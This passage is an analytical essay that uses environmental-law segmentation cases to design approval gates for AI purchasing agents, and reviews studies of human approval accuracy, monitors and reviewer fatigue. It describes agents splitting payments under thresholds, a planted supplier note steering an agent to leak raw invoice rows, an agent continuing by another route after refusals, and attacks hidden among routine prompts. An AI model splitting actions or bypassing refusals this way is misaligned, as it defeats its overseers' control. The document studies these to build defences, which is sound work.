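Suppose the purchasing company's gate holds every payment over $1,000 for approval. The agent orders a $4,800 packing machine from a seller whose website doesn't accept card charges above $1,000, so it pays in five charges of $960. Each charge is under the gate's limit, so all five go through and the owner never sees an approval prompt.

Environmental lawyers call this *segmentation*, describing one undertaking as several smaller ones so that each falls below the threshold for review. Preventing it depends on choosing the right *unit of action*, the activity whose significance is judged as a whole. In this example, the unit should be the purchase rather than the card charge.

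The small effects of unrelated actions can also add up. If the agent spends $4,800 in a month on toner, chairs and coffee, the owner may want to know the total, but there is no single purchase to approve or refuse. The machine is a single purchase, which the company should make in full or not at all. A running total with a $3,000 limit would stop the fourth charge, after the company had paid $2,880 for a machine it would not receive, so the owner has to judge the whole purchase before the first charge.

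The Denali Commission defines segmentation as breaking an action into small parts in order to minimize its apparent effects, which makes motive part of the definition. But an agent always works in steps, even when nobody is trying to avoid review. An agent might also split its work deliberately to escape a check, but the company loses the same money either way, so a gate should group related actions without requiring proof of motive.

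### A road and the timber beyond it

Courts have developed several tests for whether two projects are really one. The Ninth Circuit case *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985) involved a road and logging in Idaho's Nezperce National Forest. The Forest Service assessed the road by itself and found no significant impact. It then wrote separate assessments for two timber sales that would use the road. None of the three assessments covered the combined effects, according to the case summary *Thomas v. Peterson* from AASHTO, the association of state highway officials.

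The court required an impact statement covering the road and the timber sales together. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985) notes that the court did not require the agency to show that the timber was worth more than the road would cost.

The 1978 regulations of the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) defined *connected actions*, which agencies had to study together. Actions were connected if one triggered another, if one could not proceed without another, or if they were interdependent parts of a larger action that justified them. The road and the logging fit this definition well because the Forest Service designed the road to make the timber sales possible, and the buyers needed it to get the timber out.

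The order of the decisions also matters. Once the government has paid for a logging road, refusing the timber sales would waste it, so later reviewers have a strong reason to approve them. Similarly, when the purchasing agent adds a new supplier to the company's files and pays it an hour later, the payment depends on the new record, which has little use otherwise. The check on the supplier should therefore happen when the agent proposes the record.

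### Four miles of subway

Many related projects are less tightly connected. Los Angeles planned an 18.6-mile subway, and federal officials approved an impact statement for it in 1983. The government then cut its transit funding, so the planners proposed to build only the first four miles. After a short assessment, officials found that the four-mile line would have no significant impact.

In 1985 methane exploded along the route of the remaining miles. Congress barred federal money for any tunnel through the danger zone, so the planners had to find another route. They were still considering four extensions when the government agreed to pay about $225 million for the first four miles. A taxpayers' group sued, arguing that officials had to review the entire future system before paying for part of it.

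The group lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Taxpayers Watchdog, Inc. v. Ralph L. Stanley* (1987). The judges considered four factors for deciding whether part of a larger plan can have its own review:

- The part begins and ends at sensible places.
- It is useful by itself.
- It leaves other choices open for the rest.
- It does not irretrievably commit federal money to the rest.

The judges agreed that the four-mile line had always been the first part of a larger project. But it would be worth having even if the rest were never built, because it connected the main railway station, downtown and a crowded residential district, and officials expected it to cut the trip across downtown by a quarter. The taxpayers' group had also conceded that the earlier study of those four miles was adequate, which made this an easier case than most.

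The Federal Highway Administration's regulations have similar requirements. A highway project must connect logical end points and be a reasonable expense even without other improvements in the area.

These factors help the gate assess an agent's first steps. If the agent orders 20 sample labels before printing 5,000, the sample is useful whether or not the company goes ahead, so the gate can treat it as a separate purchase. A nonrefundable $500 deposit on a $12,000 order is useful only if the company completes the order, and the prospect of losing the deposit would be a reason to continue. The gate should therefore assess the full $12,000 order when the agent proposes the deposit.

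### Four upgrades of one pipeline

The hardest cases involve steps that nobody planned as a series. Between 2010 and 2013, the Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company added larger pipe along almost 200 miles of a line that carries gas from Pennsylvania to New Jersey. It applied for permission in four parts of roughly 130, 7, 40 and 8 miles. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves such pipelines, reviewed each part separately. Opponents said that the 40-mile part cleared 265 acres of forest and that the four parts together permanently deforested 628 acres.

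In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014), the D.C. Circuit ruled against FERC, which had argued that each new section of a pipeline was useful by itself because the company had signed contracts with customers for the extra gas. The judges replied that the same argument would let a company divide a pipeline into hundred-yard pieces, as long as it found customers for each piece. Gas did not enter or leave the line between the new sections, so every customer's gas went through all of them.

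The parts also depended on each other financially. The first upgrade added 350,000 units of daily capacity with 130 miles of pipe. The 40-mile upgrade added 636,000 units, about six times as much per mile. In its order, FERC credited the earlier work with making the larger increase possible at a much lower cost.

The judges gave special weight to timing. While FERC was reviewing the 40-mile part, the first part was under construction or just finished, and applications for the other two were pending for some of that time. If the first part had been in service for a decade, they wrote, the timing would have suggested that the projects were independent. The company said it had not known at the start that it would replace the whole line. The judges accepted that this might be true but considered it irrelevant, because FERC knew how the parts were connected by the time it reviewed the 40-mile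 part.

Judge Brown would have relied only on FERC's failure to study the cumulative effects. Several of the projects were already complete, and she saw little use in deciding afterward that the company should have proposed them together. Judge Silberman joined the main opinion but thought Brown had a good point. They were right that a late discovery limits what anyone can do. A gate that detects a series only at the third step can't prevent the first two, but their effects can still count in the decision on the third.

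Such claims are harder to win now. CEQ has withdrawn the regulation that defined connected actions, and the Supreme Court told courts in *Seven County* to accept an agency's reasonable view of whether neighboring projects count as one. Courts were already applying the tests to highways in the mid-1970s, before the regulation existed. Danko and colleagues count four appeals in 2025 that involved segmentation or connected actions, and agencies won all four. This is weak evidence of a change, because agencies won 72 percent of all NEPA appeals that year and at that rate would win all four about 27 percent of the time.

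### Two exclusions for one drilling project

An agency can also divide a project by applying a different categorical exclusion to each part. In the Ninth Circuit's *Friends of the Inyo v. United States Forest Service* (2024), the mining company KORE wanted to look for minerals in California's Inyo National Forest. It planned to build 12 temporary drilling pads, drill for up to a year, and then tend the site for up to three more years while the plants grew back. The pads and temporary roads would disturb about 0.82 acres.

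In July 2020 the Forest Service told KORE that the project needed an environmental assessment. The company objected. In November the agency wrote that it was "trying to fit the project into a Categorical Exclusion", and chose one for mineral exploration lasting a year or less. More than 1,500 public comments followed, some of them pointing out that the restoration would take longer than a year. The Forest Service then added a second exclusion, for improving wildlife habitat, to cover the later years. (This is the same exclusion that Judge McShane set aside in 2026 in *Oregon Wild*.)

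Neither exclusion covered the whole project, and the court held that the agency could not combine them. The Forest Service's regulation required a proposed action to fit within "a category", in the singular. Many exclusions also limit time or size, and those limits would have little effect if an agency could get past one by adding another exclusion.

The judges borrowed an example from the trial court, in which a six-month drilling project might be harmless on its own. But if the agency also moved some buildings, realigned two miles of road, replaced a bridge, sold the surrounding trees, put up utility lines and changed the course of a stream, with an exclusion for each, it could hardly claim to expect no significant effects from them combined. It might also keep a "short-term" project going indefinitely by renewing its approval every six months.

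Judge Bumatay dissented, arguing that any mistake was harmless because the project would disturb less than an acre and nobody had identified a significant effect. The majority described his reasoning as "zero plus zero is zero".

This would be right if the effects were zero, but an exclusion covers actions that *normally* have no significant effect. Suppose "normally" means nine times out of ten, and the risks are independent. If a project uses eight exclusions, as in the trial court's example, the chance that at least one part has a significant effect is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 percent. With two exclusions, it is 19 percent. Neither figure includes harm caused only by the combination, such as when felling trees makes a diverted stream more likely to flood.

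Bumatay's argument is stronger for this project, since the second phase consisted mostly of monitoring and replanting. Legal Planet's *NEPA in the Ninth* concedes that the dissent "doesn't have a bad argument." But it notes that an assessment would have considered alternatives, perhaps including less sensitive places to drill. It adds that neither side mentioned the 2023 amendments, which let an agency skip an assessment if "one of" its exclusions covers the action.

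The April 2026 guidance from the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) is more permissive. An agency's procedures may allow several exclusions to cover one action, provided the agency makes a single determination that the project "considered in its entirety" is unlikely to have a significant effect. CEQ gives the example of a project that also needs a separate authorization to acquire land. The Denali Commission still requires one exclusion to cover the whole action.

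CEQ's condition is sensible, but it might not have changed much at Inyo. The Forest Service had already checked the whole project for extraordinary circumstances, so it could probably have written the single determination that CEQ wants. The guidance is also not binding, and an agency that relies on it may have trouble with the words "one of" in the statute.

Most of an agent's tasks need several allow rules, so checking their combined result is more useful than banning combinations. The check is needed because two rules that are harmless separately can together permit something harmful. Suppose one rule lets the agent copy reports into a shared folder, and another lets it give suppliers access to shared folders. Each rule may have a long, clean record, yet together they let suppliers read the company's reports. With 20 rules there are 190 pairs, too many for the owner to test in advance,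 so the gate has to check the combined result when the agent proposes the step that would complete it.

### Size limits and motives

European law has dealt with a similar problem regardless of why a project was divided. The European Union requires an environmental assessment for projects likely to have significant effects, and lets member states set thresholds for some types of project. Ireland required an assessment only from 50 hectares (about 124 acres) for peat extraction, 70 for planting new forest, and 100 for reclaiming land.

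The European Commission, which enforces EU law, took Ireland to court. Its evidence, set out in the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), included a survey of the Burren, a limestone landscape known for its wildflowers and ancient remains. People had bulldozed and reseeded 59 sites there, covering 256 hectares. The average site was just over 4 hectares, less than a twentieth of the limit. At Clonfinane Bog, peat extraction began in 1994 on an area below the threshold. No one asked whether the extraction needed an assessment until 1996, when it covered more than 50 hectares.

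Ireland already had a rule against some splitting. When someone planted a forest, officials also counted any adjacent land the same applicant had planted in the past three years. But several developers could still plant an entire protected area if each stayed under 70 hectares. Ireland replied that EU law expressly allowed thresholds, and that the Commission had proved only a theoretical possibility of abuse.

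The European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland, holding that if a country ignores cumulative effects, all projects of a certain type may escape assessment even though together they are likely to have significant effects. The ruling applies both when one developer splits up a project and when many developers each have a small one. Ireland lowered the assessment thresholds for peat and forestry projects in 2001, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization.

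The new rules did not settle the matter, since a better definition of a project does little good if nobody looks for the small ones. In June 2026 the Commission referred Ireland to the court again because people were still cutting large amounts of peat without permission or assessment, especially on sites below 50 hectares. The European Commission's *Commission decides to refer Ireland to the Court of Justice* says that local authorities are not enforcing the law despite evidence of illegal cutting.

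Under American banking law, by contrast, motive matters. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Anyone who splits up a larger sum to avoid the report commits a crime called *structuring*, even if the money was earned legally. A shopkeeper may deposit $9,000 every Friday because that is what the shop earned, but breaks the law by splitting $27,000 into three deposits so that the bank won't report it.

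Banks must also follow a rule that ignores motive. If a bank knows that the same person has made several cash deposits in one day, it must add them up and report a total over $10,000. This rule is the better model for an approval gate. A criminal court should establish motive because a conviction can mean prison, but a gate only decides whether to ask for human approval, and it has a fraction of a second to do so.

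### Finding an agent's unit of action

The simplest case is several commands sent together. Programmers often join commands on one line to run in sequence, and auto mode in Claude Code evaluates the whole chain as one action. Commands sent minutes apart have to be linked some other way, and the legal tests offer possible criteria.

| What the agent does | Unit of action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for one machine in five charges | The whole purchase | No single charge buys anything useful |
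| Orders toner on Monday and chairs on Thursday from one shop | Each order | Each is useful without the other |
| Adds a new supplier, then pays it | The record and the payment together | The payment depends on the record |
| Signs up for a $400-a-month service for a year, with no right to cancel | The $4,800 commitment | The first step commits the company to the rest |
| Signs up for the same service with a right to cancel each month | Each month's payment | The company can still stop |

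Software can find most of these links in the company's records. Before clearing a charge, the gate can look up the order it belongs to and use the value of the whole order. For the packing machine, it would send the owner one prompt for $4,800 when the agent proposes the first charge. If the owner agrees, the other four charges can go through without prompts, as long as they go to the same seller and don't exceed the approved total. Grouping the charges gives the owner a more accurate prompt that takes no more time than one for a single large payment.

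Some series become recognizable only partway through, as the pipeline did. Suppose the agent buys a $900 shelf unit, finds that it works well, and buys five more over the next two weeks. Each purchase is useful by itself, and the agent never planned to spend $5,400 refitting the warehouse. The gate can add up the past month's orders of similar goods from the same supplier and prompt the owner when the total passes $1,000. The prompt would come at the second unit, in time for the owner to decide about the other four.

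Payments are fairly easy to group because they have amounts and order numbers, but information is harder to group. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an accounting agent that reads payroll data, a finance agent that puts the results in a budget report, and a sales agent that sends the report to a customer. Each step looks ordinary, and the sales agent may have no information about where the figures came from.

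The system sends every agent's actions through one shared gate, which records what earlier actions in the session read and wrote. On a public benchmark of 1,220 cases, it caught 96.59 percent of unsafe actions and wrongly intervened in 1.96 percent of safe ones. It can trace only information that passes through a program it monitors, so it would not recognize the payroll figures if an employee retyped them by hand.

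### Permitted steps that complete a forbidden task

Even when a gate detects such a connection, a person may still need an explanation of it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies how to provide one. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". A supplier's note contains a planted instruction, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

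An ordinary approval prompt would make sending the file look fine, because the user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file's name is unremarkable. The request breaks the user's instruction only because of what went into the file several steps earlier.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what the agent's tools actually do, without relying on the agent's account. When the agent makes a file, the monitor gives it the history of every file that the agent read to make it. It may therefore record a source that contributed nothing, but it won't silently drop a sensitive one. Before an action with outside consequences, it works out the combined effect and reaches one of three verdicts:

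- *Unknown*, if the record is too incomplete to judge.
- *Violation*, if the effect would break the user's restriction.
- *Allowed*, in all other cases.

Keeping "unknown" separate prevents the monitor from treating missing evidence as a sign of safety. A reviewer can also see whether to object to the action or look for more information.

The researchers then tested four ways of presenting requests, each with 20 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six about harmless requests and six about harmful ones, for a total of 960. The ordinary prompt had a short description of the action. The second version added the exact details of the command, and the third added the user's original instruction and a log of earlier events in time order. The last version contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant events and put one sentence about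 their combined consequence above the buttons. For the invoices, volunteers read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
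| Instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from the extra information in the log. Reviewers approved 66 of 120 harmful requests with the ordinary prompt and 39 with the log, a gap probably too large to be chance. They approved 29 with the summary, but this further gain is uncertain. After adjustment, the approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the summary than with the log, with a 95 percent range from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

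The summary didn't help where it should have mattered most, with violations that depended on a link across several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such harmful requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the summary. These groups are too small to prove much, but a one-sentence summary may be too short to explain how information moved through three or four files. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation for such cases.

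Half of the requests in the study were harmful, far more than a real reviewer would see. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 are harmful and the study's rates still apply. With ordinary prompts, reviewers would approve five or six harmful requests and refuse about 82 harmless ones. With the summary, they would approve two or three and refuse about 140. The summary would stop about three more harmful actions but add 58 wrongful refusals and 4.7 hours of reading. At $60 an hour and $5 for each wrongful refusal, the added reading and refusals would cost about $570, so the summary would be worthwhile if the average harmful action cost more than about $185. Reviewers who rarely see a harmful request may pay less attention, which would reduce the benefit.

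The summary can help only if the monitor finds the problem. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor at 120 points where an agent was about to break the user's restriction. It detected 107 violations (89.2 percent), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. At 120 harmless points, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. It detected a higher share of violations when the proposed action alone was enough to reveal them (95.0 percent) than when they depended on earlier steps (86.2 percent).

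The monitor also served as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns, with no person involved. Two small language models each did 120 runs designed to lead them astray. They did something forbidden in 52 and 58 of these runs without the gate, and in 6 and 7 with it. The gate also caused each model to complete four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks.

Tracing what each file came from made a large difference. Without it, the monitor caught only 60.0 percent of violations that depended on earlier steps, and with no memory of earlier steps, it caught 20.0 percent. The benefit was clearer than the one Yu and colleagues found. Tracing is probably most useful to companies whose agents often turn private data into files for outsiders.

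The gate also needs a nearly complete record. When the researchers removed part of it, the monitor caught only 63.8 percent of violations that depended on earlier steps. Because the gate blocked everything it couldn't judge, the agents completed only 76.7 percent of harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the cases it can't judge to a person, with a note of what is missing. For the auditor's file, the note might be "No record of what this file was made from", which the owner could settle by opening the file.

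### Units that are too wide

Grouping actions can go too far. In 1987 opponents of a plan to widen Interstate 270 near Washington, D.C., argued that officials should have included a connecting spur and several interchanges in their review. The court disagreed, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Coalition on Sensible Transp. v. Dole*, because the widening was useful without the spur and the interchanges served separate purposes. Every road in a network brings traffic to the others, and if that were enough to make them one project, repairing a bridge would require a review of the whole network. The pipeline in *Delaware Riverkeeper* was different because it ran in a single line with no branches.

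A company's purchases also form a network, because they all come from one bank account and most support the same products. If the company treated a year of orders as one action, that action would certainly be significant, but the owner would still not know which orders to check.

Reviewing actions in groups can hold up many harmless ones, even when the groups are only moderately large. Suppose 5 percent of the agent's actions need approval, and these are spread at random. If the gate holds a whole group whenever any action in it needs approval, it will hold 40 percent of groups of 10 and 92 percent of groups of 50. In practice it would hold somewhat fewer, since risky actions tend to occur together, but most of the held actions would still be harmless.

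Tracing information has the same weakness. The totals the user wanted to send to the auditor also came from the raw invoice rows, so a gate that blocked every file with those rows in its history would block the file the user had requested. Hossain and colleagues avoid this by checking how the agent made the file, which lets it add up the rows but not copy them. This is harder than recording which files the agent read, and a monitor that can't do it reliably must either block useful work or ignore some of the history.

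Grouping many steps into one approval can also deprive people of useful choices. When the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) reviewed the Willow project in Alaska, it considered only plans for developing the entire oil field, partly to avoid segmentation. The Ninth Circuit accepted this in 2025, although a separate opinion argued that BLM should have considered smaller plans, as Danko and colleagues report. But BLM had approved only three of the five proposed drill sites without saying why less than the whole field was now acceptable, so the court sent the decision back for an explanation. An owner who gets a single prompt for a $60,000 warehouse refit has a similar problem if $9,000 of it is for lighting that the company doesn't need. The prompt should give the total and list the parts that the owner can remove.

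The greatest danger of a wide unit is that one approval may cover too much. If the owner approves "refit the warehouse" as a single action, the agent could treat every later purchase as part of it. The gate should use wide units to decide when to prompt and narrow ones to decide what an approval covers. Approval for the $4,800 packing machine should cover five charges to one seller, and a sixth charge should need a new prompt, even if it is for $40.

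## How much a human approval is worth

A gate that groups an agent's charges into one accurate prompt still relies on the owner to notice errors. In the prompting rule, *r* is the share of errors that the reviewer catches. Researchers measured this share several times in 2026, with results ranging from about one in seven to two in three.

### Recorded and informed approval

When someone clicks "allow", the gate records an approval. The record proves they had a chance to refuse, but not that they understood the action. An *informed approval* comes from someone who could see what the action would do, knew enough to judge it, and could still stop it.

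A primer from the Social Science Research Council, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, gives a similar list for overseeing agents. People need to know what the system can do, observe what it does, control it, and intervene in time.

Many approval prompts don't show the user what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. One prompt showed the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever program is in that file.

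Other prompts come too late or have too little effect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the person is notified but has no control. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

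Courts reviewing agency decisions distinguish a reasoned finding from a bare conclusion. In *Grand Canyon Trust*, the judges rejected a one-sentence finding of no cumulative effects. A click on "allow" usually comes with no reasons, so the only way to learn how much it is worth is to test the people who click.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

In the largest controlled test, Anthropic planted a dangerous command among the approval prompts of 1,053 paid testers. The testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not for what. Nothing dangerous ran, even if they approved it.

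The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode's classifier stopped 937 (89 percent). The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5 percent. They would have stopped about 16 if people and the classifier made mistakes independently, so the commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people too. Adding the testers' check to the classifier's would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

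The decline over a session fits *approval fatigue*, in which people who answer many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 percent of prompts in ordinary use, compared with the 93 percent it reported in March. This high approval rate is weaker evidence of fatigue, because if 99 percent of an agent's requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of them.

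The 13.6 percent figure also calls for caution. Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and some may have allowed the command because a test environment seemed safe. The company doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped in this study, so the comparison covers only one kind of error, allowing harmful commands. People who click quickly see more prompts, which may explain part of the decline after 50 prompts.

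None of this seems likely to explain the whole gap between 13.6 and 89 percent. But the study is better evidence about people paid to answer routine prompts than about an owner protecting the company's bank account.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that allow the company to use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity the company tested.

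Unlike the tester study, this comparison covers real users on real projects. Its weakness is that the percentages cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the monitoring flags 100 manual sessions and 300 auto-mode sessions. The published percentages would then mean about six harmful sessions with manual approval and seven with auto mode. Auto mode would look much safer among flagged sessions but be slightly worse overall.

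Users also choose the mode, and may choose manual approval for dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic about its customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most tasks but checks every step by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even when reviewers are careful. The production figures therefore add only modest support to the tester study.

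### What independent studies found

Outside researchers have mostly found higher detection rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people who did not work in software and had them supervise an assistant through a simulated day of travel and email. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6 percent of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1 percent of the actions the task required.

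*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) uses data from a browser game in which players approve or deny a programming agent's commands under time pressure. Across 409,000 decisions, the average player caught about two-thirds of the threats. Only 20.8 percent of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands, and 7 percent approved everything.

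The table compares these results with Anthropic's and with the ordinary prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested.

| Reviewers | How common harmful requests were | Harmful requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers in coding sessions | One planted command per session | 13.6% |
| Volunteers shown ordinary prompts | 50% | 45.0% |
| People supervising a simulated day | 39% | 59.6% |
| Players of the browser game | About 34% | About 66% |

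The studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but people did far better when harmful requests were common and they had reason to expect them. Lack of knowledge probably isn't the main problem, because players in the game missed only 11.7 percent of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases a whole disk, while Anthropic's testers missed 86.4 percent of commands that the company calls clearly dangerous. In real work, harmful requests are rare and come without warning, so conditions are closer to those in Anthropic's study.

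A smaller experiment suggests that the alertness people gain from seeing an agent fail may fade after a single uneventful task. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six programming tasks with an agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39 percent. They fixed 12 of 24 when the previous task had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 when a correct task had come in between. These numbers are small, and overall the participants did no better after a visible failure than before one, so the pattern may not be real.

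Participants also had little sense of when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it. Time spent is an imperfect sign of care, but a gate can measure it, and it is probably more useful than asking reviewers if they are sure.

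*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 percent often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61 percent among those who carefully review most or all of an agent's code, so reviewing code carefully does not seem to make developers review approval prompts carefully. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70 percent, compared with 43 percent of the rest). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which suggests that it does not arise only because heavy users hear of more incidents.

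*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22 percent from the earliest tenth of their reviews to the latest tenth. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. But the agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust.

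### The prompting rule with measured detection

Under the prompting rule, *r × p × L > c*, the expected loss that a prompt avoids must exceed the cost of asking. In the earlier example of a $10,000 payment, *p × L* is $10 and *c* is $2.

| Detection rate | Expected loss avoided | Net value of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, a perfect reviewer | $10.00 | $8.00 |
| 59.6%, the simulated day | $5.96 | $3.96 |
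| 17%, early in a coding session | $1.70 | –$0.30 |
| 13.6%, all the paid testers | $1.36 | –$0.64 |
| 5%, after 50 or more prompts | $0.50 | –$1.50 |

An approval prompt is worthwhile with a perfect reviewer but not with one who catches 13.6 percent of errors, because the break-even rate is 20 percent.

However, the $2 covers two minutes of checking, and a careless reviewer spends less time than that. In the simulated day, participants spent about eight seconds on each action, which costs 13 cents at $60 an hour. If a reviewer spends eight seconds on a payment and catches 13.6 percent of errors, the prompt still avoids $1.36 of expected loss, so a careless glance can pass the rule. It is still a poor use of the prompt, because a careful two-minute check that caught every error would net $8 instead of $1.23.

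Wrongful refusals can matter more than the reviewer's time. Yan's participants refused 5.9 percent of the actions their task required. If the owner refused correct payments that often, the $2 prompt would be worthwhile only if each wrongful refusal cost less than about $67. An owner who knows the suppliers should make fewer of these mistakes than participants in a simulation, and can often fix one by approving the payment an hour later.

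The owner can also measure *r* directly. Every few days, the gate could show a prompt for an invented invoice with the wrong bank details and log whether the owner refuses it. No money would move even if the owner approved it. If the owner caught 18 of 30 test prompts, the detection rate would probably lie between 41 and 77 percent, which is rough but enough to rule out 13.6 percent. The tests might also improve attention. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28 percent of hidden defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing their first results. Practice may explain some of that gain.

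### How one prompt weakens another

The prompting rule treats each prompt separately, but a reviewer has a limited supply of attention. If an extra prompt makes the reviewer less careful with all the others, that loss belongs in the cost of asking. Let *d* be the fall in the detection rate that one more prompt causes, and *S* the total expected loss at stake in the other prompts. The condition becomes:

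**r × p × L > c + d × S**

Suppose the owner answers 20 prompts a day about large payments, each with an expected loss of $10, and catches 17 percent of errors. The prompts avoid $34 of expected loss a day. The owner then adds 80 prompts a day about minor purchases, each with an expected loss of $1, mixed in with the others. Assume the owner still catches 17 percent of errors in the first 50 prompts each day but only 5 percent in the rest. The average rate falls to 11 percent. The prompts about large payments now avoid $22 of expected loss and those about minor purchases avoid $8.80, for a total of $30.80, down from $34.

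The owner answers five times as many prompts but avoids less loss than before, even without counting the extra time. The minor prompts save $8.80, but they cause the owner to miss $12 of errors in the large payments.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores the same effect in a simulation with 125 agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 prompts, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further prompt, down to a minimum of 20 percent. The share of dangerous actions that get through falls from 57 percent when the reviewer sees every action to 42 percent when the reviewer sees only the riskiest 64 percent.

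An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, an attack hidden among 50 harmless actions succeeded 40 percent of the time when the gate required approval for nearly every action, and never when it required approval for roughly a quarter of routine actions. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation supports the logic but not the exact numbers.

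Showing people fewer prompts doesn't guarantee that they will read them. Yan had a third group of participants set standing rules before the simulated day. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. Yet they approved 66.8 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3 percent in the group that reviewed every action individually. Choosing to be asked may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study can't establish the reason.

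People seem to review an agent's actions more carefully when it asks for approval at obviously important moments. The 22 participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) almost always examined the agent's action when it asked them to confirm something like placing an order. Otherwise, they tended to accept its choices.

### What to do about a reviewer who misses most errors

If the owner catches only 13.6 percent of errors, the natural response is to add a warning or a second prompt. A better warning may help, as the consequence summaries did to some extent. But if detection stays low, the company should stop relying on the approval. For the $10,000 payment, the choices might compare as follows:

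| Response | Cost of the response | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow without asking | $0 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 13.6% | $2 | $8.64 | $10.64 |
| Block it, and have the owner pay by hand | $5 | The owner's own errors | $5 or more |
| Use a payment service that recovers 90% of mistaken payments | $3 | $1.00 | $4.00 |

The $5 and $3 are invented, and a different choice might be best with another company's figures. With these figures, asking a reviewer who misses most errors is the worst of the four choices. It also creates a log in which every payment has a human approval, and someone investigating a loss might take that log as evidence that the company had been careful.

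Some companies already limit actions instead of asking a person to approve them. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, deny the most dangerous commands outright, including those that delete a folder and everything in it. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice can be consistent with the 13.6 percent figure, because someone who checks five changes to a live database in an afternoon, knowing what each could destroy, is in a very different position from a tester on the sixtieth routine prompt. It is plausible that such reviewers do much better, but no study in the table measured them.

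### Approving a plan

An agent can also present a plan at the start of a task and ask for one approval. The purchasing agent might propose to refit the warehouse with 12 purchases from three suppliers, for no more than $9,000. The owner can then object before the agent has spent anything.

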